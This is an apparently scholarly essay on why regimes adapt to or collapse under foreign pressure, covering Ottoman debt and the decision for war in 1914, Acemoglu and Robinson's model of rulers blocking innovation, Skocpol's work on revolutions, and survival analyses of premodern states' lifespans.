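The Ottoman government first borrowed on European markets in 1854, to pay for the Crimean War. It kept borrowing for two decades and spent most of the money on its armed forces. By the mid-1870s, debt payments took about half of its revenue. In October 1875 it announced that it would pay only half the interest in cash, and in 1876 it stopped payments altogether.

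A settlement in 1881 halved the face value of the debt. In return, the government handed several taxes to the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, whose council mainly represented European bondholders. Its own staff collected duties on goods such as salt, spirits and silk and passed the money to the creditors. Karaman and Pamuk estimate that before the First World War the Administration took in about 2% of the empire's total income, or two days' wages a year for each inhabitant. For most of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, the entire central treasury had collected less than that per person.

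The government bears some of the blame for the default because it had chosen to borrow. But it had borrowed mostly for defence, and it could not raise enough from trade because old treaties barred it from increasing import duties without the European powers' consent. The rate stayed at 8% until 1907 and at 11% after that. The one real benefit of foreign control was that the government could borrow again on better terms, because investors trusted the Administration.

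### The decision for war in 1914

In October 1912 Bulgaria, Greece, Serbia and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire together, and within weeks the Bulgarian army was about 40 kilometres from Istanbul. The CUP seized power in January 1913, during the war, and tightened its control afterwards. The Ottomans recovered the city of Edirne that summer but lost nearly all their other European territory.

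The new leaders wanted a great-power ally. On 22 July 1914 the war minister, Enver Pasha, proposed an alliance to the German ambassador, who turned him down. Karpat reports that the Kaiser overruled the ambassador two days later and that a handful of Young Turk leaders signed a secret treaty with Germany on 2 August. They then delayed entering the war until 29 October, when their fleet, under a German admiral, attacked Russian ports on the Black Sea.

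The Turkish historian Yusuf Hikmet Bayur argued that the Ottoman leaders entered the war "without any compelling reason". He thought they could have closed the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea and stayed neutral. Germany would have supported them because closing the straits cut off Russia's supplies from Britain and France. Many other accounts blame Enver personally for dragging the country into the war.

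Aksakal used Ottoman and German archives to challenge both views. He found that Ottoman leaders widely supported seeking a German alliance, and that the Ottomans went to war only when Germany threatened to withhold military aid and make a separate peace with Russia. Britain, France and Russia had offered to guarantee Ottoman territory in return for neutrality, but the offer covered only the duration of the war. A Russian diplomat reported the French foreign minister's view that such a guarantee "would not prevent us from solving the Straits question" afterwards. The Ottomans may not have seen that report, but they had obtained a similar one, in which the Russian ambassador in Istanbul proposed keeping them neutral until Russia was ready to enter the straits.

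Their fear was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't follow that they had to fight in 1914. Russia was already fighting Germany and Austria-Hungary, so the main danger would come after the war, and a neutral empire could have kept its army intact until then. Aksakal answers that many people expected the war to last only a few months, and that the Ottomans would have lost the only ally willing to accept them if they had waited. Bayur is right that the Ottoman leaders had a real choice, though they made it under a threat from abroad.

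### Two different endings

The empire fought better than its enemies expected. Its troops held off the Allied landings at Gallipoli in 1915 and captured a British force in Iraq in 1916. From 1915 the government deported and killed its Armenian subjects in a genocide in which probably around a million people died. By the armistice of 30 October 1918, British-led armies had taken Baghdad, Jerusalem and Damascus.

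The Romanovs and Habsburgs lost their thrones in the First World War, but the sultan kept his for four years after it ended. Allied troops moved into Istanbul, and in May 1919 a Greek army landed at Izmir on the Aegean coast. In 1920 the sultan's government signed the Treaty of Sèvres, which gave up the Arab provinces, divided much of Anatolia and put Ottoman finances under Allied control. By then a rival assembly was meeting in Ankara under Mustafa Kemal, an Ottoman general whom the sultan's government had sentenced to death. With weapons and money from Soviet Russia, his forces defeated the Greek army in September 1922.

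The Allies then invited both the Istanbul and Ankara governments to a peace conference. The assembly did not want the sultan's ministers to speak for a country they had failed to defend, so on 1 November it abolished the sultanate. Mehmed VI, the last sultan, left on a British warship just over two weeks later.

Foreign armies destroyed the empire, and the assembly in Ankara ended the monarchy. Defeat by itself did not end the monarchy. Bulgaria also lost the war in 1918, but its king abdicated in favour of his son, who kept the throne. The Ottoman monarchy might have survived in a smaller Turkey if the sultan had backed the resistance.

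Many of the men who fought partition had not set out to replace the empire with a Turkish nation-state. *The End of the Ottoman Empire* (Gratien, 2024) reviews five recent histories that make this point. Ryan Gingeras traces the republic to attempts to hold Ottoman lands together after 1918. Hasan Kayalı describes a mission that entered northern Iraq on Ankara's behalf in 1922, and finds that in 1923 some Turkish politicians still hoped for a federation with Kurds and Arabs.

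### Would it have outlived 1922 without the war?

If Europe had stayed at peace, the Ottoman dynasty would probably still have been on the throne in 1922. Revenue was rising, German officers were helping to rebuild the army, and the great powers had not agreed on how to divide the rest of the empire. Many Arab notables remained loyal. Mostafa Minawi's book, one of those Gratien reviews, follows a leading Damascus family whose members made careers in Istanbul and stayed committed to the empire until its last days. A new war with Greece was likely, and the government might have lost more territory, but the dynasty had survived worse.

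It is less certain that neutrality in a European war would have saved the empire. A victorious Russia would probably have demanded the straits. Russia in fact collapsed in 1917, and a neutral Ottoman government would have faced only a tired Britain and France, with no British army already in Baghdad or Jerusalem. But the Ottomans had added to Russia's economic troubles by closing the straits, so a neutral empire that left them open might have faced a stronger Russia.

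Historians disagree more about what would have survived. Gingeras and Kayalı reject the idea that the empire had to break up into nation-states. Aksakal allows that its peoples might have kept living together within the old framework, but suspects the chance had passed by January 1913, when a more radical leadership took over. By then the CUP was building a state mainly for Turks, and it could have alienated the Arab provinces even without British involvement. It could also have fallen to another coup. Neither would necessarily have removed the sultan, who had held little real power since 1909.

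In its last decade, the empire would probably have gained more from peace than from greater flexibility. The government had already replaced its army, law codes and constitution, but it was still poorer than its enemies and had almost no heavy industry. More flexibility would have helped most in the eighteenth century, when Austria and Russia were building larger armies and the janissaries and tax farmers made it hard for the Ottomans to do the same. The Ottoman fall was therefore more clearly foreign in origin than the fall of the Tokugawa or the Qing, although earlier rigidity had helped create the gap that the empire's rivals exploited.

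## Do foreign rivals make rigid regimes adapt, or break them?

The Tokugawa, Qing and Ottoman regimes all attempted major reforms under foreign pressure, and all three fell. Other regimes reformed and survived. After Napoleon took about half of Prussia's territory in 1807, its king freed the serfs and rebuilt the army, which helped defeat Napoleon six years later. Russia freed its serfs after losing the Crimean War, and the tsars ruled for another six decades. To explain why pressure saves some regimes and ruins others, we can start with why a ruler would refuse a useful change.

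### The political replacement effect

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain why many rulers have blocked railways, factories and legal reforms, even though richer subjects could pay them more tax. Such changes can also make a ruler easier to remove, and a ruler who has lost power gets none of the gains. They call this the political replacement effect. Nobody can reliably buy the ruler off, because his successors would have no reason to keep paying him once he has lost power.

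Earlier economists had mostly blamed groups that stood to lose money from new technology for blocking it. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that if a group keeps its power, it can tax the winners, so it should worry more about losing power than about losing income. Britain's landowners, for example, put up with industrialisation even though it lowered the value of their land.

Change can weaken a ruler by enriching rivals, such as factory owners. It may also make his experience less useful. If a ruler has 100 soldiers and knows that only two of his ten provinces are dangerous, he can post 50 in each of those two. If new industries unsettle the country and any province might now rebel, he can post only 10 in each of the ten. Change may also hurt him because he has survived so far by suiting existing conditions, and he may not suit new ones.

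### A model of the ruler's choice

Acemoglu and Robinson turn this into a game, which repeats every period:

1. Each citizen starts with a technology that produces an amount A. "Technology" includes institutions, such as courts.
2. The ruler allows or blocks an innovation that would raise output to αA, where α is greater than 1. The innovation itself costs nothing.
3. Chance sets the cost of replacing the ruler. It is zA if he blocked the innovation and z′A if he allowed it.
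4. The citizens keep the ruler or replace him. A new ruler always allows the innovation.
5. Whoever is now in power collects taxes.

If the ruler allowed the innovation, a new ruler has nothing extra to offer, so the citizens replace him only if z′ is below zero. That can happen if he is so incompetent that they gain just by removing him. If he blocked the innovation, they replace him when z is less than α − 1, meaning they lose less by removing him than they gain from the innovation.

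Two numbers determine how safe he is. The first, μ, is his advantage over challengers after an innovation. The second, γ, is at least 1 and shows how many times larger that advantage is if nothing changes. The costs z′ and z vary evenly within half a unit either side of μ and γμ. His chances of staying in power are therefore

if he allows the innovation: ½ + μ

if he blocks it: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

with anything above 1 counted as certainty. A ruler who survives an innovation also taxes an economy α times as large. He therefore blocks it when

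½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ)

In words, he blocks a change if blocking improves his chance of survival by a larger proportion than the change would improve the economy.

In the table's invented example, the innovation raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and the ruler's advantage is three times as large without it (γ = 3). Each choice is worth his chance of survival multiplied by the size of the economy he would then tax.

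| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of surviving if he allows it | Value of allowing it | Chance of surviving if he blocks it | Value of blocking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | 0.40 | Allows |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.66 | 70% | 0.70 | Blocks |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 100% | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0.88 | 100% | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | 1.00 | Allows |

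The weakest ruler allows the innovation because his subjects would probably throw him out for blocking it. The strongest allows it because nobody can remove him, and the same would be true of a future world government with no challengers. The rulers in between block it. With these figures, a ruler blocks the innovation if his chance of surviving it is between about 58% and 91%.

In this version of the model, if a ruler blocks change, later rulers do too, and the country advances only when a newcomer takes power. Acemoglu and Robinson then add income that comes with office and does not grow with technology, such as the profits from serf labour. The larger this income, the more a ruler has to lose, and the more likely he is to block change. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely because it raises the gains from new industry.

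The formula also implies that no ruler would block an innovation that doubled output within one period, since even a 50% chance of taxing twice as much is worth as much as certain survival without it. The model therefore better explains resistance to modest gains. This limitation matters less than it seems, because industrialisation took several generations to make countries much richer, and a ruler deciding on one railway could expect only a small part of that gain.

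### What a foreign threat changes

Now suppose that a foreign power might invade and remove the ruler. The strength of this threat, s, reflects both the invader's technology and other factors that make the invader dangerous. When s is large enough, the ruler's chance of avoiding conquest is 1/s if he blocks the innovation and α/s if he allows it. The chance is higher if he allows it because a richer country is harder to conquer.

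When s is 2, the ruler in the table with an advantage of 0.1 has a 50% chance of avoiding conquest if he blocks the innovation and a 55% chance if he allows it. Blocking is worth 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.350 and allowing is worth 0.66 × 0.55 = 0.363, so he now allows it. The ruler with an advantage of 0.2 still blocks. Foreign threats therefore reduce blocking, but only among rulers who were already close to reform.

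A stronger rival also encourages reform only up to a point. Once s exceeds α, further increases in the rival's strength reduce the ruler's chances of avoiding conquest with and without reform in the same proportion, so reform becomes less likely to work but no more attractive. If s rises from 2 to 5, the reforming ruler's overall chance of survival falls from 33% to 13%.

Reform also makes the ruler less safe at home. Before the threat appeared, he blocked the innovation and faced a 30% risk that his subjects would remove him. Once he reforms, that risk rises to 40%. A foreign rival can therefore push a regime into reforms that bring it down, much as happened to the Qing after 1901.

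### Five countries that industrialised at different speeds

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret nineteenth-century history. In Britain, the House of Lords protected the landed aristocracy, which gave up power slowly and had few feudal privileges to lose. In Germany, landowners opposed industry in the eastern provinces until about 1850, then stopped resisting after an alliance with industrialists made them more secure. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary were strong enough to block change but afraid of revolution, and their nobles profited from unfree labour. Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War, Austria after the revolutions of 1848, and Japan after American warships arrived.

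The table compares this account with estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce. The figures show industrialisation per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100.

| Country | When rulers resisted, in this account | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 | Growth, 1860–1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not in this period | 16 | 64 | 115 | 1.8 times |
| Germany | Until about 1850 | 8 | 15 | 85 | 5.7 times |
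| Austria-Hungary | Until 1848 | 7 | 11 | 32 | 2.9 times |
| Russia | Until the Crimean War | 6 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 times |
| Japan | Until the 1850s | 7 | 7 | 20 | 2.9 times |

Britain's early lead fits well. The later figures are harder to explain, because Germany pulled away from Austria-Hungary mainly after both governments had stopped resisting. Germany was about a third ahead in 1860 and at more than two and a half times Austria-Hungary's level by 1913. The lost decades may have had lasting effects, but other differences, such as coal and schooling, probably mattered too. Japan and Russia had reached the same level by 1913, although Japan is usually given as the example of successful adaptation and Russia as the example of failure.

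The Russian evidence is also less tidy than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest, because the regime of Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, was suspicious of railways but did not simply block them. His finance minister objected that they encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Yet Russia opened a short line near St Petersburg in 1837 and a much longer one, ordered by the tsar, from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson write that only one line was built during his reign.

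A more basic problem is that nobody has measured how secure these rulers felt. Acemoglu and Robinson largely infer it from history, already knowing how each ruler behaved. The Tokugawa did not allow change, though they might seem secure enough to have done so after two centuries without a serious challenge from the lords. In a longer version of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) address the same puzzle for the Ottoman Empire and China, arguing that rivals often deposed Ottoman sultans and that the Manchus were foreign conquerors who feared revolt. This is reasonable, but a historian could find some sign of insecurity in almost any ruler.

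Acemoglu and Robinson's best evidence that reform can bring down a ruler is the Ottoman sultan Selim III, who began reforms partly because he feared Russia and lost his throne because of them. But one deposition cannot show how often rulers face this danger, and Acemoglu and Robinson call their own historical interpretations "necessarily speculative".

### Why a large country may find it harder

Acemoglu and Robinson treat a country as a single place, with no provinces far from the capital. Koyama and colleagues add distance by representing a territory as a line with possible enemies at one end or both. Either one government rules the whole line or two governments rule half each. A government is strongest at its base and weaker farther away, and if it leaves too long a stretch unprotected, the people there revolt.

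If the only threat comes from one end, a single government always does better because it can use the whole territory's taxes to defend that frontier. Threats from both ends make size important. In their numerical example, Japan has a length of 2 and China a length of 18. Each unit of length yields 10 in taxes, and each government costs

10 + 0.1 × (strength at its base)²

When both threats are equally strong, the required strength is

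one government: threat + 4 × length − 4.8

each of two governments: threat − 1.6

Length appears only in the first formula because a single government must defend both frontiers from a base in the middle. The small deductions reflect the short stretch a government can leave unprotected without causing a revolt. With a threat of 5 at each end, the costs are as follows:

| Territory | Total taxes | Cost of one government | Combined cost of two |
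|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan", length 2 | 20 | 16.7 | 22.3 |
| "China", length 18 | 180 | 531 | 22.3 |

In the model, Japan can afford to defend itself only if it unites, and China only if it divides. A territory of length 1 could not defend itself at all, because it would collect 10 in taxes and defense would cost at least 11.8. Koyama and colleagues point to Korea, Vietnam and Sulu (a sultanate in what is now the Philippines), which all lost their independence to colonial powers. They expect medium-sized countries to have the strongest reason to unite and reform.

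Reform needs strength too, because people who lose from it will resist. A united Japan already has some authority everywhere, so reform requires no extra spending on control. A divided China has strong governments near its frontiers but very little authority in between. It must spend more to control the interior before reforming it, which is worthwhile only if officials expect large gains, so they are likely to disagree about whether to try.

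### The evidence from Japan and China

Chinese officials faced conflicting demands. In 1858, while Britain and France were attacking, the government gave up land north of the Amur River to avoid fighting Russia as well. In 1874 senior officials argued over whether to spend more on defending the coast or the north-western frontier. The court put two regional governors in charge of coastal defence.

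Weak local control also slowed reform. China's first working railway opened near Shanghai and was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest. Robert Hart, the British head of China's customs service, wrote that the court's policy "was not to guide but to follow events".

Ordinary Japanese also resisted reform. In 1873 and 1874 peasants rioted against the new land tax, schools and conscription, and some believed that telegraph wires carried human blood to foreigners. Some risings that decade drew as many as 100,000 people. The government crushed them and often executed the leaders, but in 1877 it also cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5% of the land's value. Popular hostility alone can't explain why China reformed less. The more important difference was that Japan's government could enforce its decisions and also afford concessions such as the tax cut.

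The model is less convincing on why China became decentralised. Provincial officials gained their own armies and taxes mainly to fight the Taiping rebels, not to defend separate frontiers, as Koyama and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore unclear how much decentralisation the foreign threat would have caused by itself. The Ottoman Empire is even harder to explain with the model, because it was large and had enemies on several sides, yet Mahmud II and his successors tried to strengthen control from Istanbul.

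The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that a single government has only one base. A real empire can keep a second army at the other end of the country, although its commander may then become a rival, as Yuan Shikai did. From the 1850s onwards, railways and telegraphs made distance less of a disadvantage. Size probably made Chinese reform slower and more expensive, but two main cases are not enough to show that it made a central government unaffordable.

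### One dangerous frontier or several

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) applies a similar model to a much longer period. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where nomads from the Eurasian steppe raided farming regions. Europe was farther from the steppe, but Vikings, Arabs, Magyars and others attacked it from several directions. A single strong threat favours a large state that can pool its resources, while several weaker threats favour separate states that each defend their own region.

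The broad pattern agrees with this. One government ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800, while Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300. Using time-series statistics, Ko and colleagues also found that each additional nomadic attack on China per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point increase in the long-run probability of unification. At the average rate of 2.5 attacks per decade, that comes to about 16 to 21 percentage points.

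Unity might instead have caused the raids, since a rich, united China was a more tempting target. Ko and colleagues argue that drought and cold on the steppe drove many of the raids, whatever was happening in China. This makes the estimate more believable, though weather harsh enough to starve nomads could also have hurt Chinese farmers. The result also concerns whether China was united, not how long each dynasty lasted. The same frontier that encouraged unification produced the Mongol and Manchu conquests, which destroyed existing dynasties.

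In the model, a unified empire without rival states next door spends less on defence and taxes less, but it leaves more of its territory exposed if attacked. Chinese collapses were rarer than European wars but often far deadlier. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 with estimated death tolls above five million, and only two in Europe.

### When the elite can refuse

In these models, a ruler who decides to reform usually can. Theda Skocpol, an American sociologist, focused on rulers whose own elites blocked the reforms they wanted. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), she compared the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, which all began in large agrarian monarchies under pressure from richer or better-organised foreign powers. To compete, the monarchies needed more money, which usually meant taxing landowners or taking away their privileges. Where landowners had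 enough influence inside the government to refuse, the monarchy could neither meet the foreign challenge nor keep the elite's support.

France is Skocpol's clearest case. In 1787, with the treasury deep in debt, the finance minister proposed a land tax that nobles would also have to pay. An assembly of leading nobles and clergy refused to support it, and so did the main law court in Paris. The king then had to call the Estates-General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614, and he lost control of it within weeks of its opening. Skocpol argues that such a crisis at the top became a social revolution only if peasants could also organise and revolt on their own.

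Her contrasting cases are Prussia and Japan. Prussian landowners controlled their local districts but had no national assembly they could use to stop the king's officials. In Japan, most samurai lived on stipends rather than their own estates, so they had little independent power once the new government decided to stop paying them. Officials in both countries could impose changes that the French king could not.

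Russia fits this pattern less well. Its nobles had little power to block the tsar, and he freed their serfs despite their complaints. Skocpol attributes the monarchy's fall mainly to the enormous strain of the First World War. If she is right, a regime can collapse under severe enough foreign pressure even if its elites don't obstruct reform.

Skocpol's evidence comes from a handful of countries, most of which she chose because they had revolutions. In a 1990 article, the political scientist Barbara Geddes looked for the same pattern in Latin America. Peru and Bolivia lost a war and valuable territory to Chile in the 1880s without a revolution, while Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Skocpol had limited her theory to monarchies that had never been colonies, so these cases do not refute it, but they suggest that defeat is a poor predictor of revolution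 elsewhere.

### The states that dropped out

In 1500 Europe had hundreds of small states and principalities with weak central authority. By 1800 prolonged competition had left a handful of powerful states in their place. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, explain this with a model in which the effect of war depends on how much money matters for winning. If money matters little, the threat of war discourages a ruler from building a tax system, because he may lose the benefits to a poorer invader. Once guns, fortresses and permanent armies made war expensive, cohesive states had good reason to invest in taxation, but internally divided states did not, because they had little hope of catching up.

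Karaman and Pamuk's tax records show a similar split between most European states and the Ottomans. Poland-Lithuania, with its parliamentary veto, is an example of a divided state that fell behind and disappeared.

An earlier version of *State Capacity and Military Conflict* adds that competition strengthened European states on average. But the average can rise even if most states don't adapt. Suppose ten states each collect 4% of national income, and then five raise their share to 8% and conquer the other five. The average has doubled, although half of the original states never changed. Studies of only the surviving states will therefore make foreign competition seem better at reforming governments than it is.

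### What decides the outcome

Whether a rigid regime adapts or breaks under foreign pressure seems to depend most on the power of its elites to obstruct reform. That power helps explain why France and Poland-Lithuania could not raise money in time and Prussia could. It also applies to the shogunate, whose lords controlled most of the land. But the outcome depends partly on the ruler's choices. He can sometimes overcome a hostile elite, as Mahmud II did with the janissaries, but only if he is willing to risk his throne.

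The next factor is revenue, because reform costs money before it brings any in. A regime that faces a threat while its treasury is full can buy weapons, pay off people who lose from reform and survive a bad harvest. Defeat often takes that money away when the government needs it most, as it did when the Qing had to pay indemnities. A rival that doesn't demand such payments leaves the regime much more able to reform.

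Extra warning time helps only a government willing and able to use it. Prussia had only six years between its humiliation in 1807 and its next war with Napoleon. The Qing had more than thirty between the burning of the summer palace and the war with Japan, and used them mainly to buy weapons and build shipyards. An early, limited defeat may do more good than a long peace, because it shows officials that their old methods no longer work.

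Size is the least certain of these conditions. A small country is easier to reform but also easier to conquer, while a large one can lose provinces and survive. Russia was far larger than Japan, yet it too began reforms within a few years of a defeat.

Foreign rivals have often forced countries to change by helping to destroy regimes that would not or could not reform them. Japan adapted only after overthrowing the shogunate, and Turkey's most radical reforms followed the end of the sultanate. Prussia and Russia, however, reformed under pressure and kept their dynasties for generations.

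## Do regimes decay when no strong rival threatens them?

A rigid regime without strong foreign rivals would face less danger of conquest but also less pressure to reform. It is hard to know whether it would decay and fall anyway, because nearly every state has had threatening neighbours. The best evidence comes from the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states and from a few empires that spent long periods without a rival of equal strength.

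### Do states become more fragile with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of state lifespans. It applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to 324 premodern states from the team's own MOROS database and 291 from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The method lines states up by age rather than by date, so a kingdom founded in 1500 BC and one founded in AD 1500 both start at year zero. The hazard rate at a given age is the number of states that end at that age divided by the number that reached it.

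An earlier study by the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found no effect of age. Luke Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, reports that Arbesman's 42 empires, from between 3000 BC and AD 600, were as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Scheffer and colleagues instead found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Kemp, who worked on both the database and Scheffer's study, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern was similar in both databases. It also held when the researchers left out dynasties, which often break up over succession.

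The invented figures below show how the two patterns differ. In one, the risk is always 0.4% a year. In the other, it rises steadily from 0.1% a year when the regime is founded to 0.7% at age 200, then stays there.

| Age in years | Still standing if the risk is constant | Still standing if the risk rises and levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 78% |
| 200 | 45% | 45% |
| 400 | 20% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

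According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the risk of death in humans keeps doubling every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives far past 100. The risk for states stops rising, which allows a few to last much longer than the rest.

Arbesman found no ageing in a small sample, and Ciliberti found none in a much larger database, so how researchers select states may matter more than how many they include. MOROS includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma, so it might exclude an empire that fell apart when its founder died. Short-lived states are also easy to overlook. One study that Kemp cites covers 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BC and 1912. The political scientist Yuhua Wang counts 49 for the same period in *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?*, including one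 that lasted less than a year.

Leaving out states that died young makes young states look safer than they were. This should mostly affect the first few decades, though, so it probably can't explain a rise in risk that continues for two centuries. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the most fragile states fall early and the older states that remain are sturdier. Individual states may therefore keep growing more fragile after 200 years, even though the average risk levels off.

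### Inner decay or easier prey?

MOROS gives the dates of each state but not the reason it ended. The end may be a conquest, a coup or a change of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, thinks outside shocks are often just triggers whose effect depends on conditions within a society. That may be right, but the lifespans alone can't show it.

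At least three processes could produce the same rise in risk. Growing domestic strain might bring a state down by itself, or it might only make the state easier for an enemy to conquer. Or the state might not weaken while its neighbours learn how to fight it, as Heather thinks Rome's did. Removing every rival would make little difference in the first case but could greatly extend the state's life in the other two.

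A computer simulation gives a rough idea of what happens when rivals are few. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) divides Europe, Asia and North Africa into regions and simulates their states from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Every two years, a state can annex a neighbouring region if it can send at least 20% more warriors there than the occupier. Its warrior elite keeps growing after it can no longer expand. When the elite in any region reaches 85% of the number the land can support, the state splits into two halves, which fight a civil war.

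In these simulations, 30% of states ended in such a split, and other states annexed the rest. Larger states had fewer neighbours able to conquer them, so a greater share of them split, and all of the largest empires did. They did not last correspondingly longer than smaller states.

Bennett's simulation matches the historical locations of large states fairly well, but he wrote the cause of civil war into its rules. The simulated rulers can't limit the size of the elite or create other careers for its members. The results therefore show that a state's size doesn't protect it from civil war if its elite always outgrows the number of positions available, but they don't show that real elites must do so.

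### What might make old states weaker?

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or extractive institutions could explain the rising risk. They did not test any of these, and the evidence for each is patchy.

The most relevant evidence on environmental decline comes from the Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States. They went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and before each one their population recovered more slowly from shocks such as drought. No empire threatened them, so they are an example of societies losing resilience without a strong rival. But slow recovery doesn't show that damaged land was the reason. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* also describes social forces that keep an old order in place: elites who benefit from it, reluctance to abandon past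 investments, and the difficulty of disagreeing with a majority.

Complexity has the neatest mathematical support. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, describe an empire's territory with the equation

growth in territory = r × territory × (1 − e^(αt))

Here t is the number of years since the empire's peak (negative before it), r is the rate of expansion, and α is how fast the burden of running the empire grows. Before the peak, the bracket is positive and the empire expands. Afterwards, the burden outweighs the gains and the empire shrinks. The curve fits 14 empires closely, after some smoothing and the removal of a few abrupt changes. For Britain, α is about 7% a year. The number of overseas colonial officers grew at a similar pace, from roughly 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

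The same curve fits Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which foreign armies defeated. The burden in the equation depends only on time, so a growing enemy coalition would produce the same shape as a growing bureaucracy. For Nazi Germany, Roman and colleagues measure the burden by the square root of the country's economic output, which is ordinarily a sign of strength. A good fit is therefore very weak evidence about whether empires shrink for domestic or foreign reasons.

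Inequality is a plausible cause of decay, but it is poorly measured. Kemp cites a calculation that the late Western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the greatest possible inequality, but a single figure can't show whether inequality was rising. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, built a model in which factions choose whether to accept the existing order or rebel. In the model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can cause a sudden collapse once political inequality has built up. The modeled state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, the opposite of Acemoglu and Robinson's unremovable ruler. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they could only check how much their results depended on their assumptions.

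The evidence for decay through extractive institutions is better in individual cases. For example, the Ottoman government repeatedly sold its future taxes for immediate cash. But it is unclear whether extraction usually increases as states age or some states begin with worse institutions.

Kemp combines several of these ideas in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" for a large society that a few people dominate by force. He argues that these elites take more and more until the society is too fragile to survive a shock such as disease, drought or war. A review of the book, *The people's history of collapse*, emphasises another of its themes, that collapse could free poor people from slavery and improve their lives. The reviewer adds that the effects depended heavily on place and period, since a region that grew one crop for the rest of an empire would suffer badly when trade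 stopped. Kemp's argument explains why an unequal state might become fragile, but it includes war among the possible shocks, so it doesn't show how long such a state would last without enemies.

### Old Kingdom Egypt

The closest precedent for a state without rivals is Old Kingdom Egypt, which lasted from about 2690 to 2180 BC. Deserts protected both sides of the Nile valley, and rapids in the river hindered attacks from the south. Egyptian kings sent armies into Nubia and the lands to the north-east, but no known foreign state could threaten their capital at Memphis.

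The rule of Egypt's Old Kingdom kings broke down even though no strong rival threatened them. Governors in the provinces began passing their posts to their sons, and kings exempted many temples from taxes and labour service. Pepi II, the last important king of the period, reigned for at least sixty years, and several short-lived kings followed him. Egypt then split between rulers based at Herakleopolis and Thebes until a Theban king, Mentuhotep II, reunited it about 2050 BC.

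Historians disagree about how much of this was political decay. In 1971 the astronomer Barbara Bell argued that a severe drought had reduced the Nile's floods and caused famine. Inscriptions from the period describe hunger, and evidence from several parts of the Middle East points to a drier climate around 2200 BC. The Egyptologist Nadine Moeller replied in 2005 that the drying was more gradual, and that local rulers wrote about famine partly to boast of feeding their people. The dates of the drought and the last kings are too uncertain to establish the order of events.

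Egypt shows that a long-lived regime can fall without a strong foreign rival. It is weaker evidence that decay alone can bring down a regime, because a bad enough drought might have toppled a healthy government too. The Egyptian regime lasted about five centuries, longer than most of the old regimes that foreign powers helped to destroy.

### Rome before and after 235

From 27 BC, when Augustus became emperor, to the early third century, Rome's only large neighbour was Parthia, which ruled Iran and Iraq. The Parthians could defeat a badly led Roman invasion, but Roman armies captured their capital, Ctesiphon, three times in the second century.

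Rome's domestic politics were much less secure. Armies fought over the throne in 68–69 and again from 193 to 197, and in 193 the imperial guard auctioned it. Emperors raised soldiers' pay to keep them loyal and put less silver in the coinage to help fund the raises. A major epidemic began in 165. Individual emperors often fell, but the system of rule by one emperor survived.

The worst crisis came after Rome's neighbours had become stronger. In 224 the Sasanian dynasty overthrew the Parthians and built a more aggressive Persian empire. Roman soldiers murdered their emperor in 235. More than 20 men held the throne over the next half-century, and most of them died violently. The Goths killed one emperor in battle in 251, the Persians captured another in 260, and large parts of the empire in the west and east broke away. The emperor Aurelian reunited the empire by 274.

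The timing of Rome's third-century crisis suggests a foreign cause, but foreign attacks did so much damage partly because any successful general could try to become emperor. Historians disagree about how severe the crisis was, since North Africa and some other provinces suffered much less than the frontiers. In the two centuries when Rome had no strong rival, its domestic weaknesses caused civil wars but did not destroy the regime.

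### Han and Tang China

China's Han dynasty, founded in 206 BC, spent much of its early history paying or fighting the Xiongnu, a confederation of nomads on the northern steppe. In 51 BC a Xiongnu ruler submitted to the Han emperor, and about sixty years of relative peace followed on the frontier. During that peace, Wang Mang, a minister whose aunt was the dowager empress, came to dominate a court with child emperors. He took the throne from the Han in AD 9, with no significant foreign involvement.

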